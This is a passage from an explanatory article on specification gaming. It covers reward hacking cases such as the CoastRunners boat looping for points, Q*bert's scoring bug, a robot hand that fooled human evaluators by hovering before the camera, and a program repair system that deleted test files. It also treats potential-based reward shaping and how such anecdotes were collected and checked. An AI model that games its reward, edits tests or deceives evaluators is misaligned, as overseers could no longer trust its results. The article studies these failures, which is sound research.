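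Evolution favoured networks that opened with a move extremely far away, because this won many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the new move, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. At one byte per square, a board a million squares on each side takes a terabyte, far more memory than an ordinary computer had in 1997. A program that stored only a list of moves would have needed space for just one more move.

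The score was accurate because the network did win under the tournament's rules. Its opponents' code was at fault, so they arguably deserved to lose. But the wins were no evidence of whether the network could get five in a row.

### How the researchers noticed

The exploits differed in how much warning the scores gave.

| Case | First sign of trouble | Did the scores give a warning? |
|---|---|---|
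| Deleted files | Many perfect scores at once | Yes |
| Aircraft brake | Nearly perfect programs far too early | Yes |
| Ofria's organisms | Copying rates rose when they should have stayed level | Yes, over time |
| Alternating food | Successful networks had almost no connections | No |
| Distant moves | Not recorded, though the opening moves were bizarre | Not clearly |
| Empty list, missing POST | Not recorded, though both are visible in the patched program's behaviour | No |

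Whether researchers could spot a problem from the scores depended on what they expected. Feldt became suspicious because he had an idea of how long the problem should take. A repair system is supposed to end with a perfect score, so the empty list looked exactly like a success until someone examined the patch or ran another test. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were also hoping for high scores, and found the loophole by looking inside the networks. Ofria had the most precise expectation, because his procedure was supposed to keep copying rates level and any sustained rise meant that it had failed. He later used the same measurement to discover that his first fix had not been enough.

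## What did game-playing and robot agents do for reward?

Several of these agents found a small action that earned reward and repeated it instead of finishing the task. The evolved programs described above mostly got one score at the end of a test. A reinforcement learning agent can collect reward throughout a run, so a small reward that it can trigger repeatedly may add up to more than the reward for success. A racing boat and a bicycle both went in circles for this reason. For two robot arms, the problem was instead that the reward depended on where a block was and not on how it got there.

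### The boat that circled a lagoon

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats around a course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of how well reinforcement learning systems played racing games. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the game does not directly reward progress around the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that these points would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

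The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored more than is possible by completing the course normally, and on average 20% more than human players.

Someone who saw only the boat's score, which was 20% higher than a person's, would have taken the agent for a slightly better racer, but the problem is obvious in the video. Feldt, by contrast, doubted his aircraft brakes because they were nearly perfect far too early.

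### When looping beats finishing

Looping doesn't always earn the higher return, because a learning agent usually discounts later rewards. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the race takes four times as long as one circuit of the lagoon. The race pays 10 points per circuit-time, 40 in all, and then ends. The lagoon pays only 6 points per circuit, but the boat can stay there forever. If γ is the discount factor for one circuit-time, the two returns are

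G(finish) = 10(1 + γ + γ² + γ³) = 10(1 − γ⁴)/(1 − γ)

G(loop) = 6(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 6/(1 − γ).

Looping wins when 6 is greater than 10(1 − γ⁴), which means that γ⁴ must exceed 0.4 and γ must exceed about 0.795.

| γ per circuit | Return from finishing | Return from looping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.8 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 25.3 | 20 |
| 0.795 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| 0.9 | 34.4 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 39.4 | 600 |

Engineers normally set the discount factor per decision. If a circuit takes 100 decisions, the threshold becomes about 0.9977 per decision. An agent with a factor of 0.99 would do better to finish the race, and one with 0.999 would do better to loop. The same flawed score could therefore look harmless in one experiment and lead to looping in the next because somebody changed the discount factor, a general-purpose setting.

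A bonus for finishing would help only if it were large enough. At γ = 0.9 per circuit, 40 points is just enough, but at γ = 0.99 the bonus has to be about 584. A time limit doesn't remove the problem either. Without discounting, the boat earns more in the lagoon once the limit allows seven circuits, since 7 × 6 is more than 40.

### OpenAI's proposed remedies

Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies besides more careful reward design, but did not report testing them on the boat. An agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could also judge the agent's runs or share control with it, and a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function, which might favour finishing because racing games usually reward it.

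They also explained how the third remedy could fail. An agent might learn from many racing games that driving off the road brings little penalty, then apply this lesson where leaving the road is dangerous. A neural network that supplies the inferred reward may also assign high values to strange situations that match no reasonable goal.

Agents can game human feedback too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned a grasping task from human judgments. It hovered between the camera and the object, which fooled the evaluator into thinking it was grasping the object. Further feedback can correct such a mistake if somebody notices it, and a second camera angle would probably have exposed this one.

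### Q\*bert and the blinking platforms

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a basic evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s on eight Atari games to see whether it could match a specialised one that OpenAI had used on Atari. The algorithm started with a neural network of about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round it made 798 randomly altered copies, ran each through one episode of the game, and combined the 50 best into the next network.

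In Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level while avoiding enemies. The algorithm found two strange ways to score. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so the agent could repeat this indefinitely.

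This loop broke no rule of the game. It was possible partly because the researchers let training episodes continue after the first death, to allow strategies that spanned several lives. Ending episodes there would have removed the incentive for the loop, but it would also have ruled out legitimate strategies that sacrifice a life.

The other solution was a simulator exploit. The agent completed the first level and then jumped between platforms in what looked like a random order. The game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly gained close to a million points before the episode reached its time limit. The researchers said they did not know why the game behaved this way.

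This example is unusual because we know how often the exploit worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues played the same trained network 30 times, varying only the number of idle moves at the start. It scored low in 22 games, so the exploit worked in the other 8, or about 27%. This rate applies to one network that had already found the bug, so it does not show how often trained networks find it.

The three longest training runs had average scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. Only the first average is high enough to include games worth a million points. Eight games at about 960,000 and 22 at about 10,000 would produce almost exactly that average, so the network probably never scored close to it in any single game.

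The best of these runs had an average score twenty times that of the best run of OpenAI's algorithm, which scored 12,775. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not conclude that their algorithm was twenty times better, because they compared the algorithms with a statistical test that uses only the order of scores, not their size. Their training procedure also used only the order. Under its published formula, the best copy in a round received about 8% of the total weight, whether it led by one point or by a million. The bug could therefore shape the network only by putting altered copies among the best 50 in round after round.

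Agents in other games showed milder versions of the same tendency. Unlike some reinforcement learning systems, this one did not limit the size of each reward, and the researchers noticed that agents sometimes pursued large rewards at the expense of the main objective. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appeared so it could kill them for points. It did not react when the invincibility ran out.

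In Seaquest, the agent dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. This looks just as odd on video, but it scored poorly, and the researchers attributed it to the search getting stuck. Odd behaviour is evidence of a gamed objective only if it scores higher than the behaviour the designer wanted.

### The bicycle and the soccer player

Similar loops had appeared two decades earlier, when researchers added extra rewards to make a task easier to learn. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, physicists at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. Its first task was only to stay upright, as Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?). The agent could turn the handlebars and shift its weight, and it was punished whenever it fell. It fell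 about 500 times on average before it learned to balance for 1,000 seconds.

Riding to a particular place was harder, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal. They did not punish it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

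Simple geometry shows why circling was rewarded. Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it moves closer to a distant goal and loses none for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, the bicycle moves towards the goal for half of each lap, earning about 60 points. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points once. Seventeen laps earn about 1,020 and return the bicycle to its starting point, so the agent can keep circling to earn more.

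The soccer case is less well documented. In the usual account, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a simulated player for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate to touch it as often as possible. But *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) does not mention a vibrating player. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a lecture at Brown University, uses robot soccer to warn that rewards for touching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring goals.

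They do describe a score that would have made vibrating nearly worthless. They evolved teams of eleven programs for RoboCup, a robot soccer competition, and doubted that goals alone could guide evolution, because a random team almost never scores. So they also gave credit for simpler achievements, such as approaching the ball and kicking it, but kept each kind of credit small enough that a more important achievement always outweighed it. Kicking could change a player's score by at most a hundredth of a point, while turning a draw into a win was worth 20 points.

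In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller add that a kick improved the score only if the player saw the ball roll just out of kicking range, so a player that stayed in contact with the ball would have earned nothing for doing so. They may have introduced this rule in response to the vibrating player, but they don't say so.

The evolved team finished in the middle of the rankings at RoboCup 98, with one win, one draw and one loss. It drew with the winner of its group by using an offside trap that it had evolved while playing against the previous year's champions. Nobody had programmed the trap; it came from the same search that could exploit a carelessly designed reward.

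### Why a potential cannot make a loop pay

Andre and Teller limited how much a repeated action could earn. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. They also showed that some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping came from rewards without this form.

Their method assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. It works like height on a hill, in that it depends on where the agent is and not on how it got there. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

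F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, this is just the change in potential. An agent that gains 3 points by moving up the hill loses 3 points when it comes back down. Klassen illustrates the difference with a short road on which every move costs 1 point and reaching the goal pays 100:

| Move | Original reward | With 3 extra points for forward moves only | With a potential that rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
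| Forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |

Under the one-sided bonus, an agent earns a point each time it goes back and forth, and will collect more than 100 if it does so long enough. The same trip loses 2 points under the potential, as it did without any bonus.

The general result follows from adding up the extra rewards along any route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

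[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Every intermediate term cancels, and after T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ = 1 and the route is a loop, s_T is the same state as s₀ and the total is zero. Discounting makes the argument slightly harder, because a loop then earns (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is positive if the potential is negative. This looks like a new loophole. But the loop also delays everything that comes after it. In an endless run with a bounded potential, the extra rewards from s₀ onwards always total −Φ(s₀), since γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing as T grows. An agent that first goes around the loop gets

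(γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀) + γᵀ × (−Φ(s₀)) = −Φ(s₀),

which is what it would have got without the loop.

The proof that Klassen gives covers environments with chance events as well. Let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward R and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

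Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The potential changes the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped task is also nearly optimal for the original one.

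For the bicycle, a suitable potential is minus the distance to the goal. Riding away then loses as much reward as riding closer earns, apart from the discount. For soccer, the potential could be 1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 when it is not. Gaining the ball earns γ, and losing it at the next step subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to γ. The two amounts cancel, so a player that vibrates to touch the ball repeatedly would earn no net reward.

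A good potential also has to guide the agent, and the ideal one is the true value of each state under the best policy. Designers don't know this value in advance, but they can estimate it. Klassen presents an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent crossing a grid loses 1 point per move. Each move goes in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. The researchers used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. A square 8 moves from the goal therefore has a potential of −10, a rough estimate of the points the agent will lose on the way.

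Another experiment required the agent to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state recorded which flags it already had, and each new flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the whole trip. Returning to an old flag earned nothing. Checkpoints on a race course could work the same way, with each target rewarding the boat only once, even if it reappeared on the screen.

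### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, whatever that reward is. Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's targets as a shaping reward that displaced the goal of finishing, but in Clark and Amodei's account the targets were the game's own scoring system. If OpenAI had kept that score and added a potential for progress around the course, the best policy would not have changed, so the boat would still have had the same incentive to stay in the lagoon. Potential-based shaping would have helped only if the original reward had been for finishing.

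It offers no protection against Q\*bert's blinking platforms either, since those points were part of the original reward too.

Ng and colleagues proved that the form is necessary as well as sufficient, in the sense that a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can't rule out that a bonus of another form will change the best policy. Many such bonuses are still harmless in a given task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. An engineer who knows the environment well may therefore have more freedom than the original theorem suggests, but is also less likely to need its guarantee.

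The sum above also leaves a term for the end of the run, γᵀΦ(s_T), which disappears only if the run goes on indefinitely or ends in a state with a potential of zero. If a soccer match stops while the player is touching the ball, the player keeps a bonus that it would otherwise lose on leaving the ball, so it could gain a little by reaching the ball just before the match ends. One leftover bonus is much less harmful than an endless supply of them, but it can still change which policy is best when policies are nearly tied.

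Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) describe the 1999 guarantee as applying to a single agent in a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. A team of eleven players learning at once does not fit this model, because each player's environment changes as the others learn. A vibrating player would still gain nothing by vibrating, since its extra rewards cancel out no matter what the others do, but the 1999 proof does not show that each player's best policy stays the same while the others are learning.

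The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn quickly. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential has the same effect on a learner's updates as starting it with different estimates of how good each action is. The method is safe because the potential only gives the learner a first guess, which experience can later correct, but a poor guess can waste time.

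*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that training converged only marginally faster. The potential-based rewards were, however, significantly less sensitive to changes in their scale. This helps engineers who would otherwise have to tune each bonus by hand, but it is not a strong reason to switch if the existing rewards already work. According to the same paper, robotics has mostly relied on ordinary shaping, so many robot rewards lack the 1999 guarantee.

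### The block and the table

Both robot-arm agents earned reward without repeating a loop. The flipped Lego block comes from an experiment Popov and colleagues published in 2017. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the arm received the height reward only while it was not touching the block, so it could not earn the reward by holding the block in the air.

But flipping the red block could earn as much reward as stacking it. If both blocks are 4 centimetres tall, stacking the red one on the blue one puts its bottom face 4 centimetres above the table. Turning the red block upside down on the table puts that face at the same height, so the reward gave the agent no incentive to attempt the harder movement.

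Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, which rules out the flip, and that its bottom face line up with the blue block's top face. They add that it is easy to miss such a condition. Rewarding only a completed stack would avoid many of these mistakes, but would give an untrained arm little to learn from.

In 2018 somebody reported another case on the code-sharing site GitHub. A simulated robot arm was supposed to push a block across a table to a target, but it moved the table instead. The task, FetchPush, was one of a set of robot exercises that OpenAI had released for other researchers. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for a later version of the task, the block counts as having reached the target when it is within 5 centimetres of it, and an alternative version of the reward is minus the distance between the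 two.

Suppose the block starts 30 centimetres from the target. If the arm pushes the table 30 centimetres towards the target and the block moves with it, the distance falls to zero and the agent gets full reward. The reward formula includes the positions of the block and the target, but not that of the table.

Filing this as a software issue made sense if the designers had meant the table to stay still. Fixing the table in place would then correct the exercise for everyone, whereas changing one researcher's reward would help only that researcher. Still, a real robot can push a table, so the behaviour was physically possible, unlike the leaps of Sims's creatures. A designer who expected the table to move could measure the positions of the block and the target relative to its surface. Moving the table would then leave the block 30 centimetres from the target, so the arm would have to push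 the block.

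## Were these cases dismissed as glitches?

Only two of the ten cases below involve anything like a dismissal, and one of those is not specification gaming. Researchers patched most of these faults and went back to work, but that doesn't mean they dismissed them, since dismissing a surprise means no longer looking into it. Lehman and colleagues come close to describing dismissal when they write that researchers often treat such surprises as "mere obstacles to be overcome", but removing an obstacle usually requires finding out what caused it.

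| Case | Purpose of the experiment | How the behaviour came to light | First recorded reaction | First known account in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's creatures | Animate animals that move convincingly | Not recorded, though Sims inspected the best of each run | Patched the faults | 1994, with a warning |
| Schoenauer's rock layers | Infer underground geology from echoes | An expert examined the results | Delight at the scores | 1999 |
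| Feldt's aircraft brake | Evolve varied versions of a program | Nearly perfect scores far too early | Suspected a bug and looked for it | 2002 |
| GenProg's deleted files | Repair faulty programs | Many perfect scores at once | Inspected the programs by hand | 2013, perhaps 2010 |
| Ofria's organisms | Study evolution at high mutation rates | Copying rates rose when they should have stayed level | Surprise and confusion, then a search for the cause | 2018 |
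| Punch's carbon atoms | Find new low-energy structures | Not recorded | Irritation, then a patch | 2018 |
| Hodjat's short program | Test a computing platform | It had too few rules for the task | Suspected a bug and tested every case | 2018 |
| Frénoy's genes | Study how cooperation is lost | Frénoy read the genomes by hand | Took them for an artefact | 2013, as a finding |
| CoastRunners boat | Compare learning systems on racing games | Not recorded | Delight, according to a later recollection | December 2016 |
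| Q\*bert's blinking platforms | Compare evolutionary algorithms | Not recorded | Not recorded | 2018 |

The 2018 date for the Ofria, Punch and Hodjat cases is the date of Lehman and colleagues' collection. Earlier accounts may exist, because Lehman and colleagues often cite the original research without saying whether the surprise appears in it. Most of the reactions are also the researchers' own recollections, some of them decades old.

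### Warnings in print

Sims had a practical reason to treat exploits as bugs. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, a paper on a later project of the same kind, reports his comment that the physics simulation was the hardest code to write and used more than 95% of the computing time.

Sims still told other people what had happened. In his 1994 warning about energy leaks, he added that letting creatures find them was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical. He also describes his blooper video as containing outtakes of "unexpected methods of cheating".

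Marc Schoenauer published a paper about the problem. His team tried to work out the composition of the ground from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored each candidate by a standard geological criterion based on how the waves lined up. Lehman and colleagues report that the very high scores delighted the experimenters until an expert looked at the underground layouts, which were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The expert said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could accept them. The title of the 1999 paper calls evolutionary algorithms "fitness function debuggers", so by then at least one group regarded this kind of failure as a useful test of a score.

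### Suspecting a bug and checking

Feldt first suspected that the aircraft brake results came from a bug, and he was right. Babak Hodjat's team mistakenly suspected a bug while testing a distributed computing platform on a multiplexer problem, in which some inputs select which of the other inputs to pass on. The system evolved a program with too few rules to do this correctly, so the team expected to find an error in the score.

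They tested the program on every possible case, which is practical for a small multiplexer. One with three selecting inputs and eight data inputs has 2¹¹ (2,048) cases. The program passed them all. Lehman and colleagues explain that it relied on the order in which the platform evaluated its rules. Suppose the platform applies only the first matching rule. If the first rule is "if A is on, output 1" and the second is "if B is on, output 0", the second rule does not need to add "and A is off", because the program only reaches it when A is off. The solution was valid because the order supplied conditions that the rules left out.

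In an experiment published in 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated robot arm to a target. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long, which alerted them to a problem. When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor was completely disabled. To reach distant targets, the arm turned its elbow slowly away and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round. The modification had introduced a bug, but the evolved movement was a legitimate way to cope with it.

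### The physicists who gave up

William Punch's carbon experiment comes closest to the usual story of a result dismissed as a glitch. Punch worked with physicists who had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and they used it to score candidate structures. They hoped to find a new low-energy structure resembling a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms, but the algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space.

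A model can be accurate at normal distances and still reward this. As an invented example, suppose that the energy of two atoms a distance r apart is

E(r) = −1/(r + 0.1),

with no term for the strong repulsion between real atoms at very short range. At r = 1 the energy is about −0.9, but at r = 0 it is −10. Sixty atoms form 1,770 pairs, so stacking them at one point gives a total of −17,700, far lower than any realistic structure. Nobody who used the model only on realistic structures would notice the problem.

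According to Lehman and colleagues, the irritated physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" Punch's team asked why the physics model had not caught that case. The physicists patched the model, and the next search found low-energy results that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

This account comes from Punch's side, and it omits the physicists' names, the date of the work, which law the second result broke and whether the physicists went on to improve their model. Both searches had produced an impossible result, so they had reason to expect the same from a third. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a chance from few trials, puts that chance at (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%. Someone who only wanted a new carbon structure could reasonably stop there, but the searches were also an easy way to test the energy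 model for anyone who wanted to improve it.

### The genes that looked like an artefact

Antoine Frénoy initially dismissed what he saw, but nothing in his experiment was gaming a score. He was a master's student studying digital organisms that could secrete a molecule, which helped their neighbours but reduced their own fitness. The researchers first set this fitness penalty low so that secretion would evolve, then raised it to see whether secretion would disappear. Most populations quickly lost their secretion genes. Some consistently kept them, even when the researchers repeated the second stage many times from the same starting population.

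Frénoy read the genomes of these populations and found that the surviving secretion genes often overlapped with genes for metabolism. The same stretch of DNA coded for both, but was read from the opposite strand or from a different starting point. A mutation that stopped secretion was likely to damage metabolism too, and selection removed the organisms that carried it. Frénoy had never heard of overlapping genes and thought they were probably an uninteresting artefact of the software. When he presented them at a lab meeting, colleagues told him that such genes exist in nature and that biologists did not fully understand how selection acts on them.

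*Genetic Architecture Promotes the Evolution and Maintenance of Cooperation* (Frénoy, Taddei and Misevic, 2013) presented the overlap as a finding about evolution. It showed that populations resisted the loss of cooperation better when more of their secretion genes were physically linked to metabolic genes. When cooperation evolved from scratch, these links became unusually common only if secretion reduced an organism's fitness by a relatively large amount.

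Carole Knibbe, another researcher using the same software, also nearly overlooked a result. She mentioned to the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor that genome size varied with mutation rate, and said that this was trivial. Duret replied that for the non-coding part of the genome it was a scoop. In both cases, somebody outside the experiment saw that the result mattered. Recognizing an exploit likewise takes outside knowledge when only a geologist can tell that a rock layout is absurd.

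### The boat that explained a problem

The CoastRunners boat is the clearest example of a case that was not dismissed as a glitch. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech published in October 2025, Clark (2025) recalls that when Dario Amodei found the boat circling for points, he said, "I love this boat!" and added, "It explains the safety problem." Clark says he loved the boat too.

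Amodei already had a category for the exploit, reward hacking. It was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he had published with five colleagues in June 2016. The paper noted that learning agents were already exploiting glitches to win video games. It argued that such cases seem to arise from general causes that researchers could study, in response to the view that they have little in common and merely show that individual designers were incompetent. Few people who discover an exploit have just published a paper on the subject, so Amodei's reaction is poor evidence of how researchers usually respond.

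Clark was also recalling a conversation from almost nine years earlier, and some details had changed. In the speech, the boat hits one high-score barrel in the centre of the course and bounces off walls, whereas in the original account it circles an isolated lagoon and hits three targets. Clark was using the story to argue that current language models pose the same problem, so he had a reason to remember the boat as prophetic.

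Stories of this kind can be unreliable. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of a tale about a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned to detect the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed. It concludes that this probably never happened, and that the tale may have started with a speculative question at a conference in the 1960s.

The boat case is much better documented. OpenAI published its post on 21 December 2016, and Amodei had joined the organisation only around July, so it published the discovery within about six months. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game but said that it pointed to a more general issue, and referred readers to the June paper.

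Amodei told the story himself seven months later in a podcast interview, which Wiblin published as *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). He used the boat to explain reward hacking and said that in one sense "you shouldn't be surprised", because circling earned the most points. Although the benchmark measured performance, Amodei said he had been excited about Universe, the software that ran the game, as a test bed for safety. He wanted to train an agent on one racing game and see how it misbehaved in another. The interview cannot confirm his exact words in 2016, but it makes the substance of Clark's recollection credible.

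*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to the June 2016 paper, which grouped such failures with others and argued that they would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. People who evolved creatures and rock layouts had recognised the engineering problem long before 2016.

### Why so few surprises reached research papers

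Lehman and colleagues give three main reasons why surprises like these stayed out of the literature:

1. Surprise is a subjective experience, and many researchers consider it outside the normal bounds of science.
2. The surprise usually had nothing to do with the research question, or got in its way.
3. Papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if there had been no others, and reviewers often punish authors who do otherwise.

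They believe this from experience and did not survey researchers to test it. The second and third reasons fit the cases fairly well. Feldt's 1998 paper and Cheney's 2013 paper both leave out the exploits that the researchers had to fix. The exploits that were published promptly tended to bear on the subject of the publication. The Q\*bert bug produced the highest score in its study, so the researchers could hardly report that score without describing the bug. Schoenauer's paper was about fitness functions, and OpenAI's post was about faulty rewards and did not have to satisfy academic reviewers.

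The first reason is less convincing for exploits, because a researcher can report that a program deleted the files it was tested against without saying how anyone felt about it.

Frénoy's case shows how a paper can make a discovery look more orderly than it was. Frénoy and colleagues wrote that two simple observations motivated their research: near-identical populations had different fates, and the same secretion genes seemed to survive each time. Both may be true, but a reader would not guess from this that Frénoy first took the crucial pattern for an artefact.

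Lehman and colleagues overstate their case when they say the phenomenon is "nowhere to be found in the academic literature", because their own introduction cites several published examples, including Schoenauer's. A fairer claim is that accounts were scattered and often late. Feldt's thesis came five years after his experiment, and the case of the robot arm's disabled motor seems to have gone unpublished for 22 years.

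Many real dismissals may also have left no trace. A researcher who dismissed a strange result in 1995 without looking into it would have had no story to contribute in 2018. The ten cases therefore show that some researchers took these surprises seriously, but not that most did.

### Was it reasonable to patch and move on?

For the researchers' own purposes, these cases usually were glitches. Sims needed creatures that looked alive, and Ofria could not study mutation until his organisms stopped evading the test. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* accepts that developers of fairly simple systems can fix such problems as they go, without too much harm. Its example is an advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop, which costs some revenue until somebody replaces the system.

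A patch can still be too narrow. *Genetic Robots*, a first-hand account of evolving simulated machines, describes early results that were just a tall stick falling over. The author tried to "micro-manage the goals", which only led to other kinds of cheating, and later thought it would have been better to ignore the first part of each machine's life, much as Sims had let his creatures settle before measuring them. In the author's view, the main harm was that simple cheats made it hard for more interesting machines, which started slowly, to compete. Similarly, when Krčah introduced a new jumping score, somersaulting poles replaced motionless towers.

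Publishing more of these cases may not have prevented later ones. Sims had described falling creatures and energy leaks in 1994. Krčah built on that work and still got towers, and Cheney's soft robots still drew free energy from their simulator. Each team was using a new scoring function or new physics code, which had its own faults. A reader who remembered Sims's warning might have found the cause sooner.

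*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes general causes that a researcher could find by looking beyond the individual fault. One is a measure that tracks the goal until something optimises it hard. A cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain, and the boat's points failed in a similar way. Another is complexity, since a larger system has more places for an exploitable bug, as in Sims's collision code. A third is that a computer has to calculate the reward somewhere, and the system being scored may have access to that place, as it did when a GenProg candidate deleted the test files. Restoring the files and blocking deletion would be enough to finish that experiment, but anyone building the next test would also need to ask what else the candidate programs could access.

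## How were the stories collected and checked?

Two collections appeared within a month of each other in 2018. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic asked researchers for stories about their own experiments. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, merged other people's existing lists of examples. Neither project describes rerunning any experiments, so how far to trust a story depends on who told it and what evidence came with it.

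### A call for first-hand accounts

Lehman and colleagues worried that stories told by word of mouth were prone to error and loss, and that biologists had no reason to take them seriously. The three organisers sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 for a "greatest hits" collection, covering the work of over 50 researchers. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, as Tim Taylor had already tried on an earlier paper. They posted a version with 53 authors online in March 2018, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020.

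The organisers do not give their selection criteria or describe the submissions they rejected. Some of the chosen stories came from their own work, such as the one about Clune's networks that exploited the alternation of food and poison.

They sorted the stories roughly into four categories. The counts below are of headings in the paper, some of which cover several anecdotes.

| Category | What happened | Headings | Example |
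|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | The score rewarded something the experimenter did not want | 5 | Creatures that fell over instead of walking |
| Unintended debugging | Evolution exposed an unknown fault in software or hardware | 6 | Soft robots that bounced off the floor |
| Exceeded expectations | Evolution found a legitimate solution that the experimenter had not expected | 8 | A six-legged robot that walked on its elbows |
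| Convergence with biology | The result resembled something in nature | 8 | Digital parasites that copied themselves with a neighbour's code |

The examples of specification gaming are mainly in two categories, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging, which together have 11 of the 27 headings. Citing the paper for 32 cases of gaming therefore overstates the number.

The sorting also depends on what each experimenter wanted. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. The circuit relied on electrical quirks of that particular chip, and it performed worse when Thompson disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Lehman and colleagues present it as a legitimate solution, whereas Krakovna lists it as specification gaming. Both views are defensible, because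 the circuit worked in Thompson's laboratory but would have been useless in a product that had to work at other temperatures. Thompson is not one of the 53 authors, so this story is also an exception to the rule that participants told their own stories.

The abstract describes the collection as "fact-checked". This seems to mean that someone who took part in the experiment supplied the story and co-authored the paper. Most of the stories also cite a publication about the experiment, and several link to a video. The paper does not describe anyone comparing a story with laboratory records or asking a second witness. One story, about robots that found food and then drove behind it so that competitors could not see their lights, cites only a personal communication.

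This is still a much better check than word of mouth, because anyone who invented a story would have had to publish it in front of former colleagues. It is weaker against honest mistakes. Robert Feldt was a co-author, yet the paper's explanation of the aircraft brake differs from the one in his own thesis. Patryk Chrabaszcz and Frank Hutter were also co-authors, yet the paper differs from their earlier one on Q\*bert about whether the agent exploits a bug when it jumps off the platform. In the earlier paper, the agent loses a life by jumping and then earns it back. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game has a bug and does not count the jump as a lost life.

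Documents also can't confirm that a researcher was surprised. Lehman and colleagues argue that experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise, and warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look predictable. They suggest that a future study could record researchers' physiological signals as they work and compare the signals with the researchers' own reports.

### A spreadsheet that anyone could add to

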